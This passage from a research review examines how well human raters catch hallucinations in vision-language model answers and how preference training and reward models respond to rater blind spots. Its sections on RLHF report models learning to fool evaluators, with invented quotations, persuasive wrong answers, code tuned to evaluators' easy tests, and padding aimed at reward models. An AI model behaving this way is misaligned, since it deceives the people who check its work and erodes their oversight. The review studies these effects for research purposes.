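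This review is better at catching false alarms than misses. A researcher will probably look again at a sentence that a rater wrongly rejects, but if every rater overlooks the same error, the sentence passes as correct unless a batch check catches it. The published error rates may therefore be somewhat too low.

Saito and colleagues don't report how many labels the review changed, which would have helped measure how often the raters were wrong. In a final check of 539 sentences, they judged 97% of the labels to be right. That is reassuring for the dataset as a whole but less so for models that rarely err. Raters marked 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences as incorrect. If another 3% contained errors that everyone missed, the true rate would be 9.5%, and almost a third of the errors would be unlabeled. If instead 3% of the sentences were correct but had been marked incorrect, the true rate would be 3.5%.

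The dataset also shows how well AI systems detect the errors. Each detector scored how well each sentence matched the picture, from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC for two detectors, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen correct sentence above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Model that wrote the description | Incorrect sentences | GPT-5 as detector | Gemini 3 Pro as detector |
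|---|---|---|---|
| Share Captioner (2023) | 26.6% | 85% | 85% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Qwen2 | 11.2% | 85% | 86% |
| CogVLM | 8.5% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 72% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 7.6% | 60% | 54% (own text) |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.5% | 70% (own text) | 76% |

Both detectors did worse on descriptions from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro than on those from most older models, partly because models tend to rate their own sentences too highly. GPT-4o gave its own incorrect sentences higher scores than it gave Llama 4's. But GPT-5 also had trouble detecting Gemini 3 Pro's errors, so this bias can't be the only reason.

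The drop also isn't simply due to errors being rarer, because the AUROC doesn't depend on how many sentences are wrong. CogVLM and GPT-4o had almost the same error rate, yet both detectors did better on CogVLM's errors. Saito and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler mistakes. For example, Qwen2 wrote that a slice of pizza had been "partially" removed, and raters marked the sentence as incorrect.

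Mistaken labels could make the drop look larger than it is. If raters wrongly rejected 1.5% of all sentences, those mistakes would make up about 6% of the sentences marked incorrect for Share Captioner but 23% for GPT-5, and no detector could be expected to find them. A detector with a true AUROC of 86% would then appear to score about 84% on Share Captioner's text and 78% on GPT-5's. The figures for GPT-5 are also based on only about 145 incorrect sentences.

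In HalDec-Bench, models made the fewest errors in the first sentence of a description, the most in the second to fourth, and fewer again after the sixth, where they often added general closing remarks. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, by contrast, the share of false object mentions kept rising as the caption went on. With descriptions like HalDec-Bench's, a rater who skips the last lines may miss fewer errors than the LLaVA-1.5 result suggests, but one who reads only the opening would miss most of them.

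Incorrect sentences also sounded more likely on average than correct ones, as measured by the probability Llama 4 assigned to their wording when the sentences were paired with random images. This is probably because models that fail to use the picture properly describe what such a scene usually contains. A rater who relies on what sounds plausible would therefore miss these errors and could even come to favor them.

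### What rarer and subtler errors mean for people

Share Captioner averaged almost nine sentences and 2.3 errors per image, while GPT-5 averaged four or five sentences and 0.3 errors. If errors occur independently, more than 90% of Share Captioner's descriptions contain at least one, compared with about a quarter of GPT-5's. A rater would check about 15 sentences for every error in GPT-5's text, compared with about four in Share Captioner's. At ten seconds per sentence, that is two and a half minutes of checking per error for GPT-5 and 38 seconds for Share Captioner.

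The effect on comparisons is even larger. Under the same assumption, two descriptions with GPT-5's error rate would both be error-free about 55% of the time. The rater would then have to choose on other grounds, such as detail or style, and would be right to. But as in the earlier calculation, this also gives the rater less reason to look at the next picture.

Subtlety is a separate problem from rarity. A rater reading quickly might still notice a rare error that stands out, such as a purple laptop. If the remaining errors are a slightly wrong posture or a misplaced bottle, a rater can look at the right part of the picture and still accept the sentence. In the break-even calculation, subtlety lowers the chance that a rater notices an error after checking a claim, whereas rarity lowers the chance that the rater checks it at all.

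The evidence that stronger models make subtler errors comes from AI detectors, though, and people may find different errors hard to spot. SHEEP doesn't clearly support the claim. Its raters agreed most about answers from Gemma 3, the largest of the five models (alpha 0.50), and least about those from Qwen3-VL (0.30). This isn't a fair test either, because agreement also depends on how many errors each model makes. A direct test would measure how many of each model's known errors people catch.

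### When human labels are the answer key

POPE is a widely used test of object hallucination, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answers come from labels that people gave to 500 photographs for an earlier dataset. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people review the photographs again and agree on each label.

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
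| Yes, the object is there | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, it isn't there | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from confusing similar or related objects. The original raters had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels came from things that were hard to see, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. Many ambiguous labels depended on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

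Most of the absent objects were easy cases, which helps explain why "yes" labels were wrong more often, even though confirming that an object is absent should take a more thorough search. In POPE, only 0.3% of the "no" labels were wrong for objects chosen at random from those without a label. The rate was 2.6% for objects that are common in photographs and 2.2% for objects that often appear alongside the ones present. An invented object in an AI answer is probably more like those in the last two groups, since a model is more likely to add a chair to a dining room than an elephant.

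The labeling mistakes changed which models ranked highest. Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 models with the old and new labels. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered "yes" more often, and the wrong "yes" labels had given it credit for saying that absent objects were present. The models' original scores were close together, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them.

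These raters were labeling objects, not checking an AI's sentences, so their error rates don't apply directly to preference raters. The new labels may also contain mistakes, because two people who decide together can talk each other into the same mistake.

### Experts and the rules they follow

Three experts judged each answer for Multimodal RewardBench. All three agreed on whether the answer was correct in 61% of cases at first, and in 75% after Yasunaga and colleagues narrowed the instructions to major errors and omissions.

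These raw rates can be converted to the free-marginal alpha that SHEEP uses. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so unanimity on 75% of answers means that two experts agree about 83% of the time. That gives an alpha of 0.67, up from 0.48 before the instructions changed. The new instructions made about as much difference as switching from random model answers to human-written ones did in SHEEP.

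The experts may have agreed more because they no longer had to decide about small or doubtful errors, not necessarily because they saw more. They also had to reject an answer that left out something important, whereas SHEEP's raters judged only what the answer said.

For comparisons between two answers, the researchers report that "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%, which is less impressive than it sounds because chance alone would produce a high rate. The term probably means that no two of the three experts preferred opposite answers. That would happen 56% of the time if each expert chose at random between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. If the term instead means that at least two experts made the same choice, the chance rate would be 78%.

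The experts found errors that an answer key would miss. On college-level questions, the researchers selected model answers that had reached the correct result, then removed about 40% of them because experts found flaws in the reasoning.

### Comparing image and text studies

Raters of text disagree about hallucinations too. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five raters judged whether a reference text supported each AI output, such as a translation or a paraphrase. They were often not close to unanimous, which suggests that people lack clear-cut intuitions about hallucinations, though the researchers caution that five raters per output is a small number. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest in the same series, raters marked the wrong words in text answers in many languages. As Mickus and colleagues note, its raters disagreed about where errors begin and end, much as SHEEP's raters did.

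Other text studies report far higher agreement. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers per language compared original sentences with versions edited to contain an error, and classified the error. Their kappa was 0.72 for Arabic, 0.75 for English and 0.81 for Turkish. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) used a similar method for longer outputs and reports kappas of 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi.

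| Evidence | Task | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Find any error in a random model answer | Free-marginal alpha | 0.41 |
| Image | Find a planted error | Free-marginal alpha | 0.57 |
| Image | Experts look for major errors | Free-marginal alpha, converted from unanimity | 0.67 |
| Text | Classify the error in an edited sentence, with the original beside it | Kappa | 0.72–0.81 |
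| Text | Classify the error in a longer edited output, with the original beside it | Kappa | 0.74–0.83 |

This table doesn't establish that text is easier to check, because the text raters had a large advantage. They saw the original beside the edited version, so they could see at once which words had changed and only had to decide whether the change was an error and of what type. A rater of image answers has to find the doubtful words first. Raters would probably also agree about images if they saw an accurate description next to a copy in which someone had changed "black laptop" to "silver laptop".

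Choosing a different text study could reverse the ranking. Agreement among raters who judged the helpfulness of text answers in PreferRead had an alpha of only 0.25, lower than any of the image figures. But helpfulness depends partly on taste, so this comparison would be just as unfair to text.

The studies also use different agreement statistics. In the example at the start of this section, identical labels gave 0.33 with one chance correction and 0.76 with another, a larger gap than between the highest and lowest figures in the table. How much the correction matters depends on how common errors are, and error rates range from nearly every item in a set of planted errors to about one sentence in fifteen for GPT-5. Converting all the studies to one formula would fix only part of the problem, because raters may also search differently when they expect an error in every item.

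## Votes and training: what raters' preferences teach models

People who vote on answers only have to say which one they like, while annotators have to mark errors. Bad habits can enter when people vote, when a reward model learns from their votes, or when the model being trained learns which answers score well. Researchers have studied each step, but rarely together and rarely with known visual errors.

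### What voters reward

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) analyzed 30,000 of these comparisons in which the user had uploaded an image. The votes date from February to September 2024, and newer models have long since replaced those compared. About 14,000 users voted, making only about two comparisons each on average. However, they supplied their own images and may have known what was in them, which crowdworkers usually don't.

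The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model. A longer answer may win because stronger models happen to write more, or because voters like length. To separate the two, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for style to the ranking of text answers, and the ranking changed. Chou and colleagues applied the same method to images. The probability that the answer from model A beats the answer from model B becomes

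$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots\big)$$

where β is a model's strength. Each *z* is the normalized difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is the weight of that feature. Setting every γ to zero gives the ordinary ranking. When the researchers estimate all these numbers together, a model gets less credit for wins that its long answers would predict.

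If two equally strong models write captions that differ by one unit of normalized length, a length coefficient of 0.46 means the longer caption wins about 61% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.17, it would win about 54% of the time.

| Task | Length coefficient | Named-entity coefficient | "Both bad" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 0.46 | 0.09 | 11% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 0.12 | 14% |
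| Humor | 0.30 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Reading text in images | 0.25 | 0.14 | 21% |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 0.15 | 22–26% |
| Coding | 0.20 | 0.12 | 29% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 0.08 | 31% |
| Entity recognition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 22–26% |

Chou and colleagues suspect that models usually get the main subjects of an image right, so both captions are acceptable and voters choose between them on style. The "both bad" votes fit this explanation, since length generally mattered most in the tasks where voters were least likely to reject both answers, although entity recognition is an exception.

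The low share of "both bad" votes for captions is what we would expect if the captions were good, but also if voters never checked them. The captions probably did contain errors. In HalDec-Bench, 8.2% of the sentences in GPT-4o's descriptions were wrong, and GPT-4o was among the top three models for captions in VisionArena. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 35% of five-sentence captions contain an error, and in nearly 60% of pairs at least one caption does. Many of these errors would be small, and a voter could notice one and still reasonably prefer the fuller caption.

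Longer answers may also tend to be better. The formula accounts for each model's overall strength, so the length coefficient mostly reflects differences between answers by the same models. If a model's longer answers are its better ones, even voters who checked everything would tend to favor them. *Search Arena* (2025), a similar analysis of votes on text answers that draw on web searches, describes its findings as purely correlational for a similar reason.

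The latest length coefficients for image votes still seem to date from 2024, although adjusting for style has become standard. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a newer ranking that also relies on votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. None of these adjustments corrects for false claims. If two captions are equally long and voters prefer the one that falsely mentions a silver laptop, the adjusted ranking still counts their votes as evidence that the model that wrote it is stronger.

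### Agreement with experts, and models built to win

To see whether the votes were reliable, Chou and colleagues had doctoral students, serving as experts, judge some of the same comparisons. On a sample of 100, voters and experts chose the same answer 72% of the time when ties were excluded, while the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine points, so the voters may be as good as the experts or noticeably worse.

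The experts gave their own preferences and did not check the answers against a key, so if both groups liked long captions, that shared preference would count as agreement. It could also contribute to the strong correlation (0.88) between rankings based on the two groups' votes. Chou and colleagues stress that their data measure preferences, not factual accuracy.

Voters don't seem to agree with experts any less on images than on text. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 72.5% agreement with experts on 100 comparisons from another image site. In *Search Arena*, where the evidence is text, users and experts agreed 68% of the time, excluding ties. The samples are small, the questions differ, and people can disagree about style as well as facts, so the similar rates are weak evidence of how well either group checks answers.

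Some developers may have trained their models to win votes. InternVL2, an open model, ranked seventh for captions but eleventh for homework, and it did worse in most categories after the adjustment for style. Chou and colleagues point out that InternVL2 and another model, Reka Flash, wrote unusually long answers for models of their class, and suspect "preference hacking". Their evidence is indirect, because a developer could end up with a wordy model without trying to win votes.

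A later case provides firmer evidence, though it did not specifically involve images. In April 2025 LMArena, which runs the site, stated that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (reprinted in Willison, 2025). This shows that a developer considered votes worth optimizing for, but not that the model's answers were less accurate.

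### Reward models that barely need the picture

A reward model learns to predict people's choices, possibly by an easier method than the raters used. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), who are not the VL-RewardBench team, tested how much reward models depend on the image. They trained an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model on three sets of preference pairs. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. For POVID, researchers inserted hallucinations into good answers, so the altered version is always worse. For RLHF-V, people corrected errors in model answers, and the corrected version counts as better.

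Reward models trained and tested on the text alone picked the better answer in about 90% of new pairs from the same dataset, an average of only 1.2 percentage points below models that had the images. Models trained with images lost only 2.8 points when the researchers removed the images for the test.

Accuracy was much lower when the test pairs came from a different dataset, even with the images. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the standard reward models got right. Guessing would give 50%.

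| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The average is 91.4% for familiar data and 68.1% for unfamiliar data. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences between the datasets. A reward model trained on only 3,000 instructions from VLFeedback did about as well on unfamiliar data as one trained on 79,000.

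The better answer is the longer one in 31.5% of pairs in POVID but 67.8% in RLHF-V, so a reward model that learned the shortcut of favoring short answers from POVID would be wrong about most pairs in RLHF-V. Length is not the only shortcut, because the text-only models still did well on familiar data when Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs so that longer answers were better half the time. In POVID, for example, the inserted errors often came with descriptions that had nothing to do with the question, and a reward model could learn to penalize irrelevant description whether or not it was true.

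These results don't show that human raters take text-only shortcuts. An AI supplied the labels in VLFeedback, and POVID's labels follow from how the researchers built the pairs. RLHF-V's data come closest to human judgment, but people there edited answers instead of choosing between them, and their edits may have left traces in the wording. POVID does show that a reward model can ignore the picture even when the labels are right. Careful raters would not prevent this if the better answers also had a recognizable style.

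The same problem can arise from which models write the answers. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) attributes the style bias of the multimodal reward model IXC-2.5-Reward to the use of a single model to write the rejected answers for some types of data. The reward model could then learn to recognize that model's style. Similarly, if human raters compared a model whose answers were careful but dull with one whose answers were careless but lively, a reward model might learn to tell the two apart without learning to check the answers.

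A reward model can also have stronger biases than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of text answers, found that features such as verbosity and list formatting had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. If the same happens with images, a trained model could pad its captions even though the raters disliked padding.

### Measuring and reducing the shortcut

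Li and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the reward models lose when the shortcuts fail. They trained a text-only copy of each reward model on the same pairs, tested it on unfamiliar data, and split that data into the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong. They then tested the standard reward model on each group. The difference in accuracy is the "shortcut-failure degradation". For example, if the standard model got 85% of the first group right and 45% of the second, the degradation would be 40 points.

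The difference ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data, and averaged 39.5. This suggests that the standard reward models relied heavily on wording, though that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Some pairs are hard or have wrong labels, and both models would tend to fail on those even if neither used a shortcut.

Their remedy gives more weight to pairs that can't be settled from the wording. During training, the text-only copy and the standard model each have a loss for every pair, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The weight of a pair is

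$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

Suppose the standard model gives the right answer a probability of 80%. If the text-only copy gives it 40%, the pair's weight is about 0.80. If the text-only copy gives it 95%, the weight falls to 0.19. After training, the developer discards the copy and uses the standard model.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% but lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. The small loss is expected, because shortcuts work on data that resembles the training set.

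The method might also help with careless raters, though Li and colleagues did not test it on labels from such raters. If a rater chose the silver laptop because the description was lively, the text-only copy would easily predict that choice, while a model that used the image might not, so the pair would get a low weight. This could work only if other raters had looked at their pictures often enough for the reward model to learn what an accurate answer is.

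They tested whether better reward models select better answers. A vision-language model wrote 64 answers to each question, the reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded it. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, the score without selection was 43.4. The standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered it to 39.9, and the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. On a test of hallucination, the standard model improved the score from 3.26 to 3.55, and the reweighted version improved it to 3.61. A reward model can therefore select answers that are more faithful to the image but worse overall.

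Accuracy on a benchmark of preference pairs may not reveal such differences. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, two reward models trained on different halves of the same artificial errors tied on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. The researchers then retrained a reward model on answers labeled by an automatic checker. The retrained model reduced hallucinated objects in captions by 5.1 points, even though it scored lower on every reward benchmark.

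### Better ratings, same hallucinations

The earliest experiment to collect human choices, train a vision-language model on them and test the result had mixed results. Sun and colleagues collected their 10,000 comparisons from raters who were told to put honesty first. Before and after training, they measured general answer quality with LLaVA-Bench, hallucination with their own MMHal-Bench and object recognition with POPE. Higher scores are better on all three.

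| Seven-billion-parameter model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| After, with a small reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| After, with a larger reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| After, with a larger reward model that also read captions | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary preference training made the answers seem much better but did not change how much the model hallucinated. A larger reward model made the answers seem better still, again without reducing hallucination. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the trained model exploiting the reward model with longer answers. The quality scores may have been open to the same exploitation, because the LLaVA-Bench answers were graded by a text-only version of GPT-4 that could not see the pictures.

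Models hallucinated less when the reward model could also read captions or explanations that people had written for each image. Both reward models learned from the same human choices, so the raters' labels must have contained more information about accuracy than the ordinary reward model could use. This is some evidence that the raters were not the only source of error. But the caption version also added penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to closed questions, and the table doesn't separate the effects of these penalties from those of the captions. The caption version also did slightly worse on POPE.

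One of the researchers' own examples shows how hard such changes are to judge. The model was asked where a photograph was taken. According to the reference answer, a slogan welcoming people to Houston suggests an airport in that city. Before preference training, the model answered "the Houston airport". Afterward, it placed the photograph in the baggage claim of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that a large sign gave the airport's name and location. Sun and colleagues present this as a more helpful answer. But if the sign carries only the slogan, the answer includes an invented detail, and a rater would have to read the sign to notice.

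### When visual accuracy rose

Zhang and colleagues report broader gains from MM-RLHF. More than 50 annotators scored and ranked the answers, and experts sent poor work back. When all the answers to a question were equally good, an annotator added an error to one. When all were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one. The researchers then trained three models with a variant of direct preference optimization that gives more weight to pairs of answers with a larger gap in reward.

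| Measure, before and after training | LLaVA-OV (7B) | LLaVA-OV (0.5B) | InternVL2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest POPE questions, higher is better | 87.1 → 87.7 | 86.0 → 86.6 | 86.8 → 86.9 |
| Descriptions with an invented object | 44.0% → 41.7% | 42.7% → 42.3% | 38.7% → 37.0% |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 38.5% → 38.5% | 49.0% → 46.3% | 55.2% → 55.4% |
| WildVision-Bench win rate, higher is better | 15.2 → 37.2 | 12.6 → 14.6 | 41.8 → 49.0 |

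Preference training therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate about images. Most measures of hallucination improved slightly, and the largest model's score on one benchmark for reading text rose from 62.3 to 69.3. But the same model scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on three tests of high-resolution or everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues note that their data contained few very high-resolution images.

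The largest model's win rate more than doubled, while its share of descriptions with an invented object fell by only about a twentieth. An AI judge picked the winners, so the win rate isn't a direct measure of what people prefer. The same model's average score on MMHal-Bench rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers containing a hallucination did not change. The grader evidently gave higher scores for some other improvement in the answers.

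These differences don't prove that the annotators neglected accuracy. A win rate can change much more easily than a score on POPE, where the models were already close to 90% and RePOPE showed that some of the official answers are wrong. The researchers also didn't train the part of the model that processes images, which may have limited how much its vision could improve. They didn't train a comparison model on labels from hurried raters, so we can't tell how much the long annotation times contributed.

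The reward model in the same project also did better when it had visual evidence in words. Trained only on the annotators' choices, it ranked all the answers correctly for about half of the test questions. When the researchers gave it the annotators' written reasons during the test, the figure rose to around 90%. Some of those reasons may have revealed which answer the annotator preferred, so the visual evidence may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a choice between two answers leaves out most of what a careful rater has found, so the reward model has to infer the reasons for that choice.

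Training can also raise preference scores without using votes as labels. Chou and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model on 100,000 arena conversations with highly ranked models. It scored higher than Meta's own instruction-trained version on WildVision-Bench (56.9 to 47.2) but lower on HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucination (45.2 to 48.6). Meta had used at least 30 times as much data, which may explain why its version was more accurate. The comparison suggests that a model can learn to imitate the style of popular answers more easily than it can learn to interpret images accurately.

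### Fewer errors by saying less

A fall in hallucinations isn't always an improvement, because a model can avoid mistakes by leaving things out. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) compares ways of constructing preference pairs automatically. One method reduced hallucination but made the trained model's captions more than 70% shorter, while others reduced it and kept captions near their original length. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench.

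*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) built its preference pairs without human raters, by checking whether a model's claims were consistent with its own answers to simpler questions. When the researchers also required the preferred answer to cover more of the picture, the share of objects the trained model mentioned rose from 50.2% to 57.8%, but its hallucination score rose from 10.3 to 25.9. The stricter rule removed 53% of the training pairs, so the smaller dataset may have contributed to that increase.

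This is a version of the trade-off in the break-even condition, and it makes raters harder to judge. A developer who sees more hallucinations after preference training might blame raters for not checking the images, even if they had checked and preferred fuller descriptions. Measuring both coverage and errors would show whether the model's descriptions had become fuller but less accurate, but not whether the raters intended that trade-off.

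### More convincing wrong answers

The strongest evidence that preference training can mislead people comes from text and code. Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from a model before and after RLHF, then compared the judgments with known correct answers. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a two-choice question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments.

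The researchers trained the question-answering model in two experiments, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's untimed judgments of similar arguments. The other was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, so that experiment covers every step from public votes to misled evaluators. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used automatic tests instead.

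| Source of the reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar answers (questions) | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes (questions) | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple automatic tests (programs) | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' true accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. When the reward came from similar judgments, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The trained models invented quotations and statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

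Evaluators were at least as careful after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most of them made more errors after training, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The answers became harder to check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word-sized pieces in which models process text, so nobody could read one in full in three minutes. In that respect they were like a crowded photograph, which is also hard to check in full.

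*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern for text answers. After RLHF, a model received the top satisfaction rating for more than 80% of its answers, but it also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric on a test called Marketplace. We can't tell from these studies how large the effect would be for images, though it would probably be larger for counts and hard-to-read signs than for the color of a laptop.

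### Is inattention the cause?

None of the image experiments described here varies only how carefully raters look and then measures what a model learns. Sun and colleagues changed the information available to the reward model, and Li and colleagues changed how it learned. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after training, but always with careful annotation. Training on raters' corrections, as RLHF-V does, changes both the raters' task and what the model learns from them.

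In a pilot study for their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and that these tests were simple. They therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). The model learned to pass the kind of test that evaluators write. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

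The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that incomplete checking in the reward can cause the problem, at least when an automatic rule replaces the raters. However, the rule was incomplete because it ran only easy tests. A rater who looks at every part of an image but can't count the flags would produce much the same reward as one who never tries.

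MM-RLHF may already contain the data for a narrower test. Its annotators scored faithfulness separately from the overall ranking, so a researcher could remove the pairs in which annotators preferred the answer they had scored as less faithful, then retrain the model. If hallucination fell more than it did after removing random pairs, the difference would show the effect of errors that annotators noticed but discounted. The test would not capture errors they missed, because an annotator who never checked the laptop would also have scored the answer that called it silver as faithful.

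## Trials of aids that help raters check pictures

A rater who overlooks the silver laptop in a long caption might catch it if a tool underlined the word "silver". Researchers have tested this and other aids on people who correct captions, check descriptions of videos, or judge answers about images they can't see. There seem to be no trials with people choosing between two written answers about an image, so we can only infer how the results apply to preference raters. Each aid also depends on an AI model or extra human effort, either of which can add mistakes.

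### Marking suspect words

An ordinary reward model gives a whole answer one score, which doesn't help a rater find the error. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that uses the image to label each token of an answer as good or bad. To make training data, they had a language model that couldn't see the images change one detail in each correct description, such as a color, a count or a position. The changed words became the examples of bad tokens.

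On similar artificial errors, the best version labeled 98.9% of tokens correctly, but a tool that marked no errors would also score above 95%, because more than 95% of tokens are good. The same version labeled 91% of sentences correctly. It did worst on spatial relationships, such as which object is on the left.

Three annotators then corrected AI-written captions from PixelProse, a public collection. Each corrected one set with suspect words marked and a different set without marks, and timed their own work. Captions took an average of 32.8 seconds with the marks and 110.7 seconds without them, and all three annotators were more than three times as fast with the marks. One set may have been easier than the other, but that probably doesn't explain such a large and consistent difference.

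Annotators later cross-checked the corrected captions, but Fu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the corrections or measure whether people using the marks had missed more errors. The annotators' speed with the marks is a reason to suspect they had. A sample caption in the paper has about 160 words, which takes around 40 seconds to read at four words per second. If the PixelProse captions were similar in length, the annotators probably went straight to the marked words, because they didn't have time to read the captions in full, let alone compare every claim with the picture.

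That would be safe if the tool marked nearly every error. In a separate check on captions for 100 images, human annotators found a "sentence-level" false-negative rate of 8.7% to 10.5%, depending on which model wrote the captions. If this is the share of faulty sentences that the tool missed, it caught about nine in ten. If it is the share of all sentences that contained an unmarked error, the tool would have missed about 95% of the faulty sentences by one of these models, Qwen2-VL-7B. The rate for that model was 9.8%, and the tool marked only 0.48% of its sentences in a larger sample from the same image collection.

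Results for GPT-4o also suggest that the tool misses many errors. It marked 0.23% of GPT-4o's sentences, whereas HalDec-Bench's raters marked 8.2%. The images and prompts differed, but probably not enough to explain a 35-fold gap.

The marks seem to point to real errors. The tool flagged 25 of 800 captions by GPT-4V, and the researchers asked GPT-4V to correct them. With the marks, it revised 21 captions, and human judges found 12 better and 2 worse. Without the marks, it revised 15, and the judges found 2 better and 2 worse.

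An incomplete tool can raise the overall catch rate while lowering it for some kinds of error. Suppose unaided raters catch half of all errors. The tool marks 60% of errors, and raters who use it catch 95% of the marked ones but only 20% of the rest. They now catch 65% overall, but their catch rate for the kinds of error that the tool misses has fallen from 50% to 20%. With the illustrative numbers used earlier (b = 0.1, L = 1), the break-even rate for those errors rises from 20% to 50%. If the tool marks color errors but misses left-right errors, a model trained on the resulting labels might get colors right but confuse left and right more often.

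Marking some errors may make raters more likely to miss the others. AI marks change where radiologists look, and one of the three radiologists in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues missed far more lesions when the marks left them out. A developer could test for the same effect in raters by planting errors in captions, marking only some of them, and comparing how often raters catch the unmarked ones with and without other marks on the page.

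### Correcting instead of choosing

In RLHF-V (2023), people rewrote the wrong parts of an answer instead of choosing between two answers. Its developers argued that a choice is often ambiguous, because two long answers can each be right about different things, and that it doesn't show the model which words were wrong. They collected about 1,400 corrected answers and reported that training on them reduced their model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. They found a worse result for the model Sun and colleagues had trained on 10,000 comparisons, although the two projects started from different models. A successor, RLAIF-V (2024), replaced the human correctors with AI models that check an answer claim by claim, and some AI judges now rewrite answers before comparing them.

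If a rater corrects an answer by only changing "silver" to "black", the two versions are equally detailed and lively, so the false one has no advantage in style and the benefit *b* drops out of the break-even calculation. An error that the rater misses stays in both versions, so training does little to favor or discourage it. In an ordinary comparison, the same error could be in the preferred answer and be rewarded. A rater who misses half the errors when correcting therefore produces weaker training data, but not necessarily misleading data.

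This advantage depends on small edits, because the model also learns to say less if raters delete doubtful claims, or more if they add details. RLHF-V's corrected answers were usually longer than the originals, so its pairs contain the length shortcut described earlier. Raters can also replace one mistake with another, and correcting an answer takes longer than voting.

### Four ways to report an error

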